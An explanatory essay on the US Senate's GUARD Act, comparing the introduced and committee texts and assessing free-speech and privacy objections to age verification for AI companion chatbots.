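# Free-speech and privacy objections to the GUARD Act's ID checks for AI chatbots

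## The bill, the committee vote and the critics

The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act, S. 3062, is a United States Senate bill on AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer open-ended questions in ordinary language. It would ban companies from offering "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a relationship or an emotional exchange, to anyone under 18. To enforce this ban, companies would have to verify that users are adults, using evidence such as an ID document or a bank record. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are not human and hold no professional license. The bill would make it a crime for a company to knowingly or recklessly release a chatbot that draws minors into sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide or violence.

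Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill on October 28, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a narrower version on April 30, 2026, with no votes against. The bill has not become law. Its opponents include civil-liberties groups, libertarians and the technology industry. Several of them accept the aim of protecting children but object to the means. A company cannot turn minors away without asking everyone for proof of age, and adults who have to prove their age may no longer be able to ask a chatbot a question anonymously.

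### The sponsors' case

The bill came out of Senate hearings at which parents described what had happened to their children. Megan Garcia testified about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after using Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. She said chatbots had manipulated and "sexually groomed" him in his last months, K-12 Dive reported. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote the bill with Hawley, thanked Garcia and two other parents, Matthew Raine and Mandy Furniss, by name at the committee's April meeting. His office printed the remarks in full in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary Committee*. The families allege that chatbots caused these deaths, and some have taken the claim to court. The bill's sponsors treat it as fact in their press releases.

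*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), a release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, collects the statements of all five original sponsors. Hawley argued at the launch that chatbots form relationships with children using "fake empathy", and that Congress therefore owes families "bright-line rules". Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, pointed to chatbots that had encouraged suicide or held "sensual" conversations with minors. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress could not wait for more children to be hurt. Hawley also said that more than 70 percent of American children use "these AI products", while Chris Murphy of Connecticut said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers turn to chatbots as a substitute for friendship. These are very different claims despite their similar figures, and the release gives a source for neither.

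The American Psychological Association's June 2025 health advisory better supports the idea that children are especially vulnerable. *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), a release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, quotes the advisory at length as saying that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from the real thing. The release also says that nearly all the major chatbot services have terms restricting unsupervised use by children under 13, but accuses the companies of doing too little to protect minors in practice.

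Blumenthal wanted a statute rather than pressure on the companies because Congress had already tried trusting social media firms to regulate themselves, and he said, "I'm done with 'trust us.'" Britt told the committee that machines able to work through some of humanity's hardest problems can also be built not to coax a child into self-harm, according to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), published by her office. Her argument supports the bill's criminal provisions, which punish companies for what their chatbots do, better than it supports the ban on companions, which would apply even to companions that were safe.

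### The committee vote

The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill at a markup, where members amend a bill and decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Hawley had prepared a substitute, an amendment that replaces everything after a bill's opening formula. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) opens with findings about companions on social media platforms and in apps that minors use. The bill as Hawley filed it in October 2025 (the introduced text) required age checks for all AI chatbots, but the version the committee approved (the committee text) requires them only for AI companions.

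Hawley called the result "a common sense, targeted, tailored effort" and the approach "very modest", adding that he had at times thought the bill should go much further. Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that federal and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, and that the law would take effect 180 days after enactment.

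The committee vote was 22-0, but some senators who voted yes had reservations. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, raised concern about "potential privacy and security risks with the age verification component" and hoped that senators would keep fine-tuning it. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that the bill "still needs some revisions". He worried about access and, according to the Medill News Service (2026), cited the Alpha School in Texas, which teaches with AI, as evidence that chatbots can do children good. The Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026) reports that Cruz had introduced a rival chatbot bill days earlier and described Hawley's ban as covering all chatbots. Hawley replied that it did not.

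That confusion is common, including among supporters. On the day of the vote, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623. Foushee said in her statement that people under 18 should not be able to interact with AI chatbots, a much broader ban than the one on AI companions described in the same press release.

Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, formally reported the bill to the Senate on May 11. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans. According to the *GUARD Act* page on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us, the committee filed no written report, which would usually explain the bill's purpose and how its parts should work. Without one, readers have only the text, the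 findings and the speeches to help them work out what the senators meant by a disputed phrase.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill went onto the Senate's legislative calendar as No. 406, which made it eligible for a floor vote but did not schedule one. In practice, the majority leader schedules floor votes. Britt asked the leaders of both parties to move quickly, but Richard Durbin of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, told the committee that the big technology companies had consistently stopped its bills once they reached the floor, according to the Miami Herald.

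Durbin's pessimism looks justified so far. On June 29, two months after the committee vote, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote. No floor vote appears to have taken place since. By early June, the House companion had only been referred to two committees, according to Congress Docket's page *GUARD Act*.

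Several later events are easy to mistake for progress on this bill:

- The House passed a package of children's online safety measures on June 29, as PYMNTS reported in *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Nothing indicates that H.R. 8623 was part of it.
- In August a different Senate committee sent forward the Kids Online Safety Act, Cruz's chatbot bill and two others. The GUARD Act is not on the list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.
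- In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on "their" AI bill, but that was S. 2938, which would set up a federal program to assess AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled no action on AI until after the November election.
- In November a bill by Hawley and Durbin was riding in a proposed amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes it as a measure that would let more victims of abuse sue online platforms. It has no connection with age checks for chatbots.

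The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the GUARD Act will lapse if it has not passed by then. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and take it back through committee without Durbin, who is retiring.

### Who the critics are

Criticism of the bill began before the committee vote, though two of the most widely read attacks and the official printing of the committee text date from May. Jibran Ludwig, a policy strategist at the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, used the phrase that stuck, "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks", in a statement on April 29, the day before the markup. Critics use "ID check" to mean mandatory age verification based on a person's real-world identity. Fight for the Future had opposed such laws for years before it took a position on this bill. In *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026), the group says it leads a coalition against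 them of more than 90 human rights, reproductive justice and LGBTQ organizations.

On May 4, Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a senior editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, took up Ludwig's phrase in *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids Could Usher in Widespread ID Checks* (2026) and added objections about parents' authority and the chatbots' own speech. On May 8, RealClearPolitics ran an essay by John Coleman, legislative counsel for AI and free expression at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organization. The essay, which RealClearWire distributed as *Senate's Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), is the most lawyerly of the three and relies on the right to speak anonymously.

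The committee replaced the introduced text with a substitute, so each objection has to be checked against the version it passed. Ludwig's group wrote before the committee adopted the substitute. Brown wrote after the vote but quoted the introduced text's definition of an AI companion. Coleman gave the maximum penalty as $100,000, the figure in the introduced text, while Duball reports $250,000. These differences don't by themselves make the critics' objections wrong.

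The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, addressed the narrower version and still found "serious problems for privacy, online speech, and parental choice". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, has a commercial stake and, like much of the industry, objects to age-verification mandates in general. Fight for the Future has no such stake and accuses the same companies of routinely abusing personal data. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned after the markup that age verification becomes "a form of identity verification", though she told the Medill News Service that Cato neither supports nor opposes legislation.

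### What the First Amendment tests require

Nearly all of these critics say the bill is or probably is unconstitutional. The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold the states to the same rule. The amendment restrains only government, so a chatbot company that chooses to check its users' ages raises no First Amendment question, though a law requiring the checks may. It protects reading and listening as well as speaking. It also limits the government's power to make people deliver messages they have not chosen, which is why Coleman objects to the mandatory disclosures. It does not protect a few categories of speech, such as true threats and obscenity. States may also keep children from seeing sexual content that is "obscene for minors", even if adults may lawfully see it.

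When a law burdens protected speech, a court must choose how strictly to review it, and that choice often decides the case. It depends largely on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. For example, a city's ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral, while a ban only on loudspeakers that carry political speeches is content-based.

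Content-based laws normally face **strict scrutiny**, which requires the government to prove that it is pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most laws fail this test. Courts readily accept that protecting children is a compelling interest, so the dispute is usually about the means. If an alternative such as parental controls or a narrower rule would protect children about as well while restricting less speech, courts strike down the law.

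**Intermediate scrutiny** is less demanding. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law can pass even if a less restrictive alternative exists. Rational-basis review is weaker than both tests. It applies to laws that do not burden protected speech, such as ordinary product regulations, and almost all of them pass.

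The two sides disagree about which level of scrutiny applies to the GUARD Act. Coleman treats the design of a chatbot as a protected editorial decision, which points toward strict scrutiny. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Medill News Service that AI companies have a more "diluted" speech interest than social media companies do, and he expects the government to have a strong chance in court. Hawley's word "tailored" is also relevant to this dispute, because courts applying either of the stricter tests consider how closely a law fits its purpose.

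Opponents would probably sue before the law took effect, and the 180-day delay would give them time. Such a suit is usually a facial challenge, which seeks to strike down a whole law rather than only its application to one party. Facial challenges are hard to win. In a speech case, the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and a judge must first work out everything the law covers before weighing them. The balance would be quite different for an age check that applied only to apps selling simulated romance than for one that applied to every search engine and airline help desk.

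## Who would have to prove their age

Ludwig's phrase, "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks", fits the introduced text fairly well, at least for chatbots, because that version would have required an account and proof of age to use almost any of them. The committee text requires both only for AI companions, so the checks it requires are no longer universal. The charge still has some merit, because the new definition of a companion contains a loose phrase that might cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. The bill's criminal offenses also still apply to chatbots of every kind, and companies that fear prosecution might check more people than the law requires.

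### What the committee changed

The official printing of the reported bill contains both versions in full, with the introduced text marked as deleted. These are the main differences:

| Provision | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | All users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions only |
| AI companion | A chatbot with "adaptive, human-like responses" whose design encourages simulated friendship, therapy or emotional interaction | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and either (A) shows persistent affection or handles "emotional disclosures", or (B) keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
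| Covered entity | Anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to people in the United States | Anyone who makes a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers" |
| Accepted proof | Government ID, or another commercially reasonable method that is reliable and accurate | ID; bank, operating-system or app-store records that derive from an ID; "any other commercially reasonable method" |
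| Existing accounts | All chatbot accounts freeze until the user proves their age | Companion accounts freeze until the user proves to be an adult |
| Repeat checks | Periodic, for all chatbot accounts | Periodic, for companion accounts |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual-content offense | Covers any chatbot that "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexual conduct | Covers any chatbot that engages minors in such conduct or describes it to them erotically |
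| Suicide and violence offense | Covers any chatbot that encourages these acts, whatever the user's age | Covers any chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under both versions, a company that offers the public any kind of chatbot is a covered entity. The committee changed which users the company has to check. If a company runs both a homework helper and a simulated girlfriend, the introduced text would have required it to check everyone, including adults who used only the homework helper. The committee text would require it to check only the people who want to talk to the simulated girlfriend. The homework helper would only have to display the notices.

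The committee also gave adults more ways to prove their age. Fight for the Future had predicted checks "through government ID or biometric scan". Under the committee text, a phone maker that once saw a customer's driver's license could confirm to a companion app that the account holder is an adult, without showing the app the license. A bank or an app store could do the same. But each of these records has to come from an ID that the user once showed to somebody, which is why EFF describes the permitted methods as "still tied to a user's real-world identity". EFF adds that millions of Americans lack a current government ID, an account at a major bank or steady access to digital identity systems. Adults among them may have trouble proving their age.

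EFF's description is less certain for the last item on the list, "any other commercially reasonable method". The bill's text neither mentions nor rules out estimating age from a face scan, which needs no document, so that method might qualify. A company using it would have to show that it identifies adults with "reasonable certainty", which is easier for a user of 50 than for one of 19. Opponents could argue that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the items before it, and those items all start from an ID. A company clearly may not rely on a typed birth date or a ticked box alone. It also may not treat someone as an adult because they share a device or internet address with a verified adult.

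The committee text dropped an especially burdensome rule from the introduced text, which would have required companies to put every user through every age-check method they used. A company that accepted both bank records and driver's licenses would have had to demand both from everyone.

On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult. They would then have to repeat the check "periodically", presumably to catch accounts that had changed hands. The text does not specify how often.

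The higher fine is real, but state attorneys general could not seek it. In both versions of the bill, the U.S. Attorney General pursues civil penalties, while a state attorney general can sue only for an injunction, a court order to comply. EFF overstates the states' role when it writes that federal and state officials would both enforce the $250,000 penalties, and Duball's report gives the same impression.

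The committee also barred the Attorney General from imposing any requirement on companies by regulation unless the act expressly authorizes it. This counts against the Trojan horse charge, because a later administration would need Congress to pass a new law before it could extend the age checks to all chatbots.

### Which version the critics describe

Brown's article mixes the introduced text with the committee text. She quotes the old definition of a companion, the 30-minute notices, and the offense of releasing a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors, all of which the committee had deleted four days earlier. Yet the fine in her article, which she corrected after publication, is the new $250,000. Her statement that anyone using a chatbot would have to prove their identity is true only of the introduced text. The mistake is understandable, since the official printing of the committee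 text came out a week after her article.

Others made the same error she did. *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, a briefing from Reason Foundation, the think tank that publishes *Reason*, describes identity verification for "every American chatbot user", along with the old notices and the old fine. The James Madison Institute (2026), a Florida think tank, wrote on May 5 that every AI chatbot would have to verify all its users. Reporters covering the vote also got this wrong. K-12 Dive, which is read by school administrators, and a Medill report published in The Fulcrum as *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) both said that all chatbot users would face age verification.

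Even a supporters' campaign page, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, describes the broader version of the bill. It notes the unanimous committee vote and praises the bill for requiring age checks "before access to AI chatbots". The announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), does little to clarify the requirement, since it lists the companion ban, the notices and the criminal penalties but does not mention age checks.

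Some of the confusion may come from the House companion bill, H.R. 8623. The draft on Blake Moore's website is timestamped April 28, two days before the Senate committee adopted its substitute, and it follows the introduced text. The House bill would therefore still require an account and an age check for every chatbot, with notices every 30 minutes and fines of up to $100,000. Critics who say that Americans would have to prove their age to use a chatbot are describing that bill correctly. Both chambers must pass identical wording before a bill can become law, so the universal check could return in negotiations. It could also return if the sponsors reintroduce the older draft in the next Congress.

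EFF is the critic that updated its objections when the bill was amended. Before the vote, it warned that the bill "could require age gates even for search engines that use AI". That was a fair reading of the introduced text, because an AI search summary takes an open-ended question and generates an answer that nobody wrote in advance. After the vote, EFF published a reassessment, which Techdirt reprinted on May 14 as *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain*. It accepted that the amendment addressed "some of the broadest concerns" and credited the drafters with recognizing that the old definition could cover search engines. Its remaining objection to the bill's scope is that the new definition of a companion is "unclear at the margins".

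### Four products under the two texts

The clearest case is a role-play companion app, where a user chats with the same fictional character for months. It counts as a companion under both versions of the bill because the character persists, the app presents it as a fictional character, and the app is designed to simulate a relationship. Every adult user would need an account and proof of age, and minors could not use the app at all. The amendment mainly gives these adults more ways to prove their age. The critics are right about both versions if "ID check" means a check on the people who use this sort of app.

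It is less clear whether the bill covers other products with a persona. A tutoring program might teach fractions through a cartoon owl that greets a pupil by name every morning. The owl is a persistent fictional character, but it is debatable whether it simulates a "sustained interpersonal relationship". Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that such tools fall into a "gray area". Hawley said at the markup that the bill would not affect schools that use chatbots for education, but the committee text has no exemption for them. Washington and Oregon both included one in their companion chatbot laws this year. A school district that licenses the program for its pupils might argue that nobody has made it "publicly available to end consumers", but a family that downloads it at home could not make that argument.

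Fight for the Future said that the bill would make "anyone who runs a blog with a comment section" check IDs. It said the same of internet service providers, and the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry blog, made a similar claim. Fight for the Future quoted the words "makes available an artificial intelligence chatbot" but did not explain how a comment section would count as a chatbot. The claim probably rests on the term "interactive computer service", which in federal law includes websites and internet providers. On a very literal reading of the bill as introduced, a blog could count as a chatbot because it is such a service, accepts open-ended input from readers, and "produces" replies that its owner did not determine in advance.

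Other readers write the replies on a blog, so courts are unlikely to treat them as an artificial intelligence chatbot. The committee text makes that interpretation even harder to support because it requires the service itself to generate the responses. The question also matters little under that text, since even a blogger who adds a real AI question-and-answer box would only have to give readers the notices, unless the box behaves like a companion.

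Fight for the Future had a stronger case on social media. It said that the bill would impose checks on anyone with an account on a platform that has "any sort of AI chatbot". The introduced text required companies to freeze "each user account" of a chatbot, and on a platform with a built-in chatbot that account may well be the user's ordinary login. The committee text leaves the same gap for platforms with built-in companions, and its findings state that companies increasingly put companions on social media. It would be sensible for a platform to ask for proof of age only when a user opens the companion. The text doesn't prevent this, but it doesn't clearly say that it is enough.

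Both versions of the GUARD Act exempt software from the definition of a chatbot if it meets two conditions. Its responses must be "limited to contextualized replies", a phrase the bill does not explain, and it must be "unable to respond on a range of topics" outside a narrow purpose. Fight for the Future conceded in a footnote that the exemption seems to be meant for customer-service bots, but said the wording would not achieve this.

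The objection has merit, because many such bots run on general-purpose language models, and customers who try can often get them to discuss other topics. Brown quotes two Cato analysts who imagine a bot that helps customize a burrito and might also write code. Because that bot is not "unable" to discuss other topics, the introduced text would have required the restaurant to check the age of everyone who ordered through it.

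The committee left the exemption's wording alone, but the consequences of failing to qualify are now much lighter. An airline bot that can also write poems would have to display the notices, and the criminal offenses would apply to it, but the airline would not have to check users' ages unless the bot counted as a companion. EFF thinks it might, since service bots increasingly recognize frustration and respond with empathy. This seems a stretch, because a bot's apology for a lost suitcase is ordinary politeness and hard to read as a simulated "emotional interaction." An airline worried about this could remove the empathetic language from its bot's replies.

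The last product is a general assistant with a memory. Suppose a woman who mostly uses one for spreadsheets tells it on Monday that her marriage is ending, and it answers kindly. When she comes back with a spreadsheet on Thursday, it asks how she is doing.

Under the introduced text, the user would have had to prove her age before using the assistant, because it is a chatbot. Whether it was also a companion affected only whether minors could use it. EFF wrote at the time that the old definition would "easily sweep in general-purpose tools like ChatGPT". Under the committee text, the company has to check ages only if the assistant is a companion. In that case it must freeze the accounts of all its users, whatever they use it for, and nobody can use the assistant without an account.

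### "Emotional disclosures from the user"

A chatbot can meet the first of the two further tests for a companion if it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The bill does not define an emotional disclosure, but in ordinary English the term covers "I'm scared about my biopsy" and "my boss humiliated me today". Because the disclosures come from the user, a company that controls how affectionate its chatbot sounds still cannot control whether it meets this test. People confide in any chatbot that answers them, so if this phrase were the only requirement, every general assistant would be a companion.

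The committee text applies both further tests only to a chatbot that behaves "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". A chatbot that answers the biopsy message with facts about waiting times, and perhaps a helpline number, seems to engage with an emotional disclosure without simulating a relationship. But if it adds that this must be frightening and asks whether the user wants to talk about it, most people would call that an emotional interaction, at least from the user's side.

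Whether an assistant counts as a companion then depends largely on what "sustained" describes. If it describes only the relationship, a single tearful conversation could make an assistant a companion. If it also describes the emotional interaction, that interaction has to go on for some time or keep recurring. The second reading is better, since courts usually apply an adjective at the head of a short series to everything in the series. It also fits the findings, which are about companions that manipulate and exploit. But it helps least the companies whose assistants remember earlier conversations, because an assistant that asks on Thursday about something a user confided on Monday is continuing the emotional interaction.

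The committee's edit broadened the definition in one respect. The introduced text covered chatbots "designed to" encourage emotional interaction, but the committee dropped those words, so the definition now depends on what the chatbot does. A company could release a companion without meaning to, because the model responds more warmly than planned or because users treat it as a friend. The text also doesn't specify how often this has to happen, so it is unclear whether a chatbot would be covered if one user in a thousand had such conversations, or only if it usually behaved this way.

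The second test causes less difficulty for general assistants. Most have a name and a consistent manner, which might count as a persistent identity, but to meet the test they would also have to present themselves as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". It would be hard to argue that an assistant is claiming to be sentient if it opens each conversation by disclosing that it is an AI system, as the bill requires. The meaning of "social entity" is unclear.

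Congress could have avoided most of this by defining companion chatbots by their primary purpose. A rival Senate bill, the *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), covers educational chatbots and those with "the primary purpose" of simulating friendship, therapy or emotional interaction "across multiple interactions". Under that test, an assistant that people mainly use for spreadsheets and recipes would not count as a companion just because some of them are lonely. The drawback is that a company could sell a very affectionate assistant and claim that its primary purpose was productivity. The GUARD Act's sponsors may have wanted to close that loophole, but it is hard to tell without a committee report.

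The sponsors' remarks favor a narrow reading. Hawley said at the markup, according to Duball, that companies could still offer children age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure. The Fulcrum reported that the bill distinguishes companions from "chatbots like ChatGPT". A court might also consider the ordinary meaning of "companion", a word few people would use for a spreadsheet helper just because it once said something kind. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it interpreted a statute that defined the term very broadly.

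Critics who work from the amended bill can still make it sound broader than it is. ITIF describes companions as chatbots "designed to show empathy, ask personal questions, and provide emotional support", but that wording appears in neither version of the bill and would fit nearly every modern assistant. An assistant that occasionally sympathizes probably falls outside the bill's definition. Assistants that remember a user's troubles and keep returning to them may or may not be covered, and they make up a growing share of the market.

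The Attorney General could settle some of this by regulation but has no duty to, and companies would have only 180 days to decide what to do. They could check everyone's age, or keep a warm chatbot with memory for users who have proved their age and give everyone else a cooler one without memory. EFF expects smaller developers in particular to "disable conversational features", block younger users or drop some tools. Any of these choices would change what people can do with a chatbot, but only checking everyone would resemble a universal ID check.

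### Whether companies would check everyone anyway

A company that is sure its chatbot is not a companion might still want to know its users' ages because of the criminal offenses. In the committee text, both the sexual-content offense and the one on suicide and violence depend on the user being a minor. A company that knows which users are minors can offer erotic fiction to adults and refuse it to everyone else, rather than having to keep every conversation suitable for a 12-year-old.

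EFF makes this kind of argument about a different bill in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*. EFF points out that one part of that package states that it does not require age verification but repeatedly imposes duties that depend on whether a user is under 17. EFF argues that the disclaimer does not remove the legal risk, especially for small services that cannot afford to defend a lawsuit. The GUARD Act does not require makers of ordinary chatbots to check users' ages, but it has no such disclaimer for them.

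Several features of the text make the prediction plausible. Reason Foundation complains that the bill has no safe harbor, which would protect a company that tests its chatbot and fixes the risks it finds. Its briefing covers the bill as introduced, but the committee did not add a safe harbor. The maximum fine is $250,000 "per offense", and the text does not specify whether violations involving 40 children would count as one offense or 40. A large company also could not easily claim to be surprised that children use its product, since a Pew survey that the Cato analysts cite found that more than half of American teenagers use chatbots for help with schoolwork.

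The committee even strengthened the incentive in one place, probably without meaning to. The old offense on suicide and violence protected users of every age, so a company gained nothing by learning who was an adult. The new one protects only minors, so a company could in principle reduce its exposure by sorting its users by age. This is a weak motive, since no reputable company wants a chatbot that talks adults into suicide.

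The new wording, however, narrows the sexual-content offense. The old version covered any chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors, which almost any language model does to some degree. Now the chatbot must actually engage minors in sexual conduct or describe it to them erotically, and the company must know this or recklessly disregard it. A company with working filters therefore faces much less risk of liability.

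Without a safe harbor, a company that checked everyone's age would get no immunity for doing so. If it let minors stay, it would know which users they were, and a prosecutor could more easily prove that it knew what its chatbot was doing with them. Age checks lower the company's legal risk only if it then excludes minors or gives them a restricted version.

Companies could lower the risk more cheaply by refusing sexual content to everyone. Brown expects this, arguing that the fines make "a strong case for limiting such discussions more generally" and that companies would train their chatbots to shut down any conversation about sex. That would be a real loss to adults, and whether the First Amendment allows the government to cause it is a separate question. But a company that refused sexual content to everyone would have little reason to check IDs as well.

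The bill's standards for age verification apply only to AI companions, so a company that chose to sort users of its other products by age would not have to check IDs. It could ask for a birth date or estimate age from the way a person writes, and demand documents only from adults who objected to the result. Some people would find that intrusive too, but much less so than handing over an ID to every website, as Ludwig pictures. Companies already have a reason to check ages because bereaved families are suing them under existing law, so if age checks increased after the bill passed, it would be hard to know how many were due to the bill.

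The prediction is most believable for general assistants whose makers want to sell adults something they could not give a child. Those companies have money at stake with both adults and minors, and a large one can afford the checks. The prediction is least believable for the businesses that Fight for the Future warned about. An airline gains nothing by learning a passenger's age, because it doesn't want to offer adults-only material such as erotic fiction. If it is worried about the offenses, it can restrict its bot to flights and baggage, which should take the bot outside the definition of a chatbot and therefore outside the offenses.

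## What is lost when chatbot use is no longer anonymous

Under the committee text, an adult who has talked to an AI companion for years under a made-up name would have to prove their age to keep using it. Coleman thinks this infringes the right to speak anonymously. In the essay that RealClearWire distributed, he doubts that someone in an abusive relationship or an employee facing harassment at work would ask a chatbot for help if it meant giving up their privacy. He also cites "Publius", the name under which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers to argue for ratifying the Constitution.

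His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People ask chatbots sensitive questions.
2. An age check makes them disclose who they are.
3. Some of them will then decide not to ask.
4. The Constitution protects anonymity, including for people who are seeking information.
5. The age check therefore burdens lawful speech.

### What people tell chatbots

Plenty of evidence shows that people confide in chatbots. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent of respondents regarded chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated it more sensitive than the contents of their email but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. Some had described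 traumatic experiences, and one had talked to a chatbot a great deal while grieving for their father.

In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health said the chatbots' follow-up questions drew out more personal details. Many thought chatbots posed a greater privacy risk than search engines or period-tracking apps, and some feared surveillance and prosecution.

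These users are also among the most likely to face an age check, because the committee's definition of a companion depends partly on "emotional disclosures". The abused partner Coleman describes could ask a general assistant for a shelter's phone number without proving her age, but she might have to prove it to use an assistant that comforted her every evening. Before the amendment, EFF warned that survivors of abuse avoid systems that force them to identify themselves, and that the bill would "entirely cut off" their use of public AI tools. The committee text would no longer cut them off entirely, but it would still restrict the tools built for emotional conversations.

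### Who would learn what

Whether an age check ends someone's anonymity depends on whom they are hiding from. An abused woman mainly needs to keep her questions from the partner she lives with, and an employee needs to keep his from his boss. An age check would not directly reveal anything to the partner or the boss, but it might leave traces, such as a confirmation email or a small charge on a shared credit card. A woman whose partner set up her phone might also be unable to use the phone's account to prove her age. But the greater danger to both users, which already exists, is that somebody picks up their unlocked phone.

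The companion company can usually read the conversations, so what it knows about the user's identity matters more. Many chatbot users have already given a company their email address, and paying subscribers have given it a card number, usually with their real name. These people would lose little anonymity toward the company, and Coleman's essay does not discuss these earlier disclosures. ID checks would take the most anonymity from people who signed up with a throwaway email address and never paid, or who use a service that requires no account.

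Users can prove their age without revealing their name. If a phone maker or app store confirms that an account holder is an adult, the companion company can learn that fact and nothing else. EFF's statement that "a system must determine and record who you are" is therefore too strong. A face scan can also estimate someone's age without a name, and the committee text does not require a company to record one. It limits companies to collecting the personal data "minimally necessary" to establish that a user is an adult or to comply with the act. But a company may also ask for a driver's license, which would give it a name, a home address and a photograph. The company chooses the method, and users who object would have to find another service.

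A company may hire an outside vendor to check IDs, and many probably would. The vendor would see the ID but would not need to see the conversations. It could still learn that a particular person had signed up for, say, an app that simulates a girlfriend, which many people would want to keep private. A phone maker or bank that confirms a user's age could learn the same thing if it knows which app is asking, though some cryptographic proofs can keep it from knowing.

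The bill's account requirement has received less attention than its ID checks, but it also reduces anonymity. Someone who now opens a new session for every question leaves unconnected conversations. A mandatory account would link them all to one identifier, even if the age check revealed only that the user is an adult. Because the bill requires companies to repeat the check periodically, the account would also have to stay linked to some proof of age.

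A single check that leaves no record would protect privacy best, but it would also be the easiest for a family to get around. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), handing a verified account to a child works best as a workaround when a service checks only once or rarely, and no method stops an adult from setting up an account for a child.

### Whether people would stop asking

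Researchers use the term "chilling effect" when people give up lawful speech or reading because they fear exposure or penalty. The effect is hard to measure because nobody records the questions people decide not to ask. No published experiment seems to have required ID to use a chatbot, so the evidence comes from related cases.

The best evidence on how people respond to online age checks concerns film clips. *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,635 American adults, recruited through online advertisements for a study of R-rated romantic films. Before participants could watch anything, they had to prove their age to AgeGuardian, a service the researchers had invented. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven versions of the check and recorded who completed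 it. No ID or photograph left anyone's device.

| Method | Share who completed it | Status under the committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% | Not enough alone |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% | Unclear |
| Age estimate from a face scan | 51% | Unclear |
| Photograph of a government ID | 23–27% | Accepted |
| Government ID plus a live check that the face matches | 18% | Accepted |

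The range for government ID covers three versions of the same check. One group received no promise about its data, a second read that AgeGuardian would use the data only to verify age, and a third also read that it would delete their identifying information afterwards. The promises made no statistically significant difference. This is a problem for the bill's sponsors, because the committee text relies on similar promises to protect users. A legal duty might reassure people more than a company's word, but only if they knew about it and believed it. *User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification* (Cranor, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a presentation of the same experiment, quotes one participant who never really trusted such assurances.

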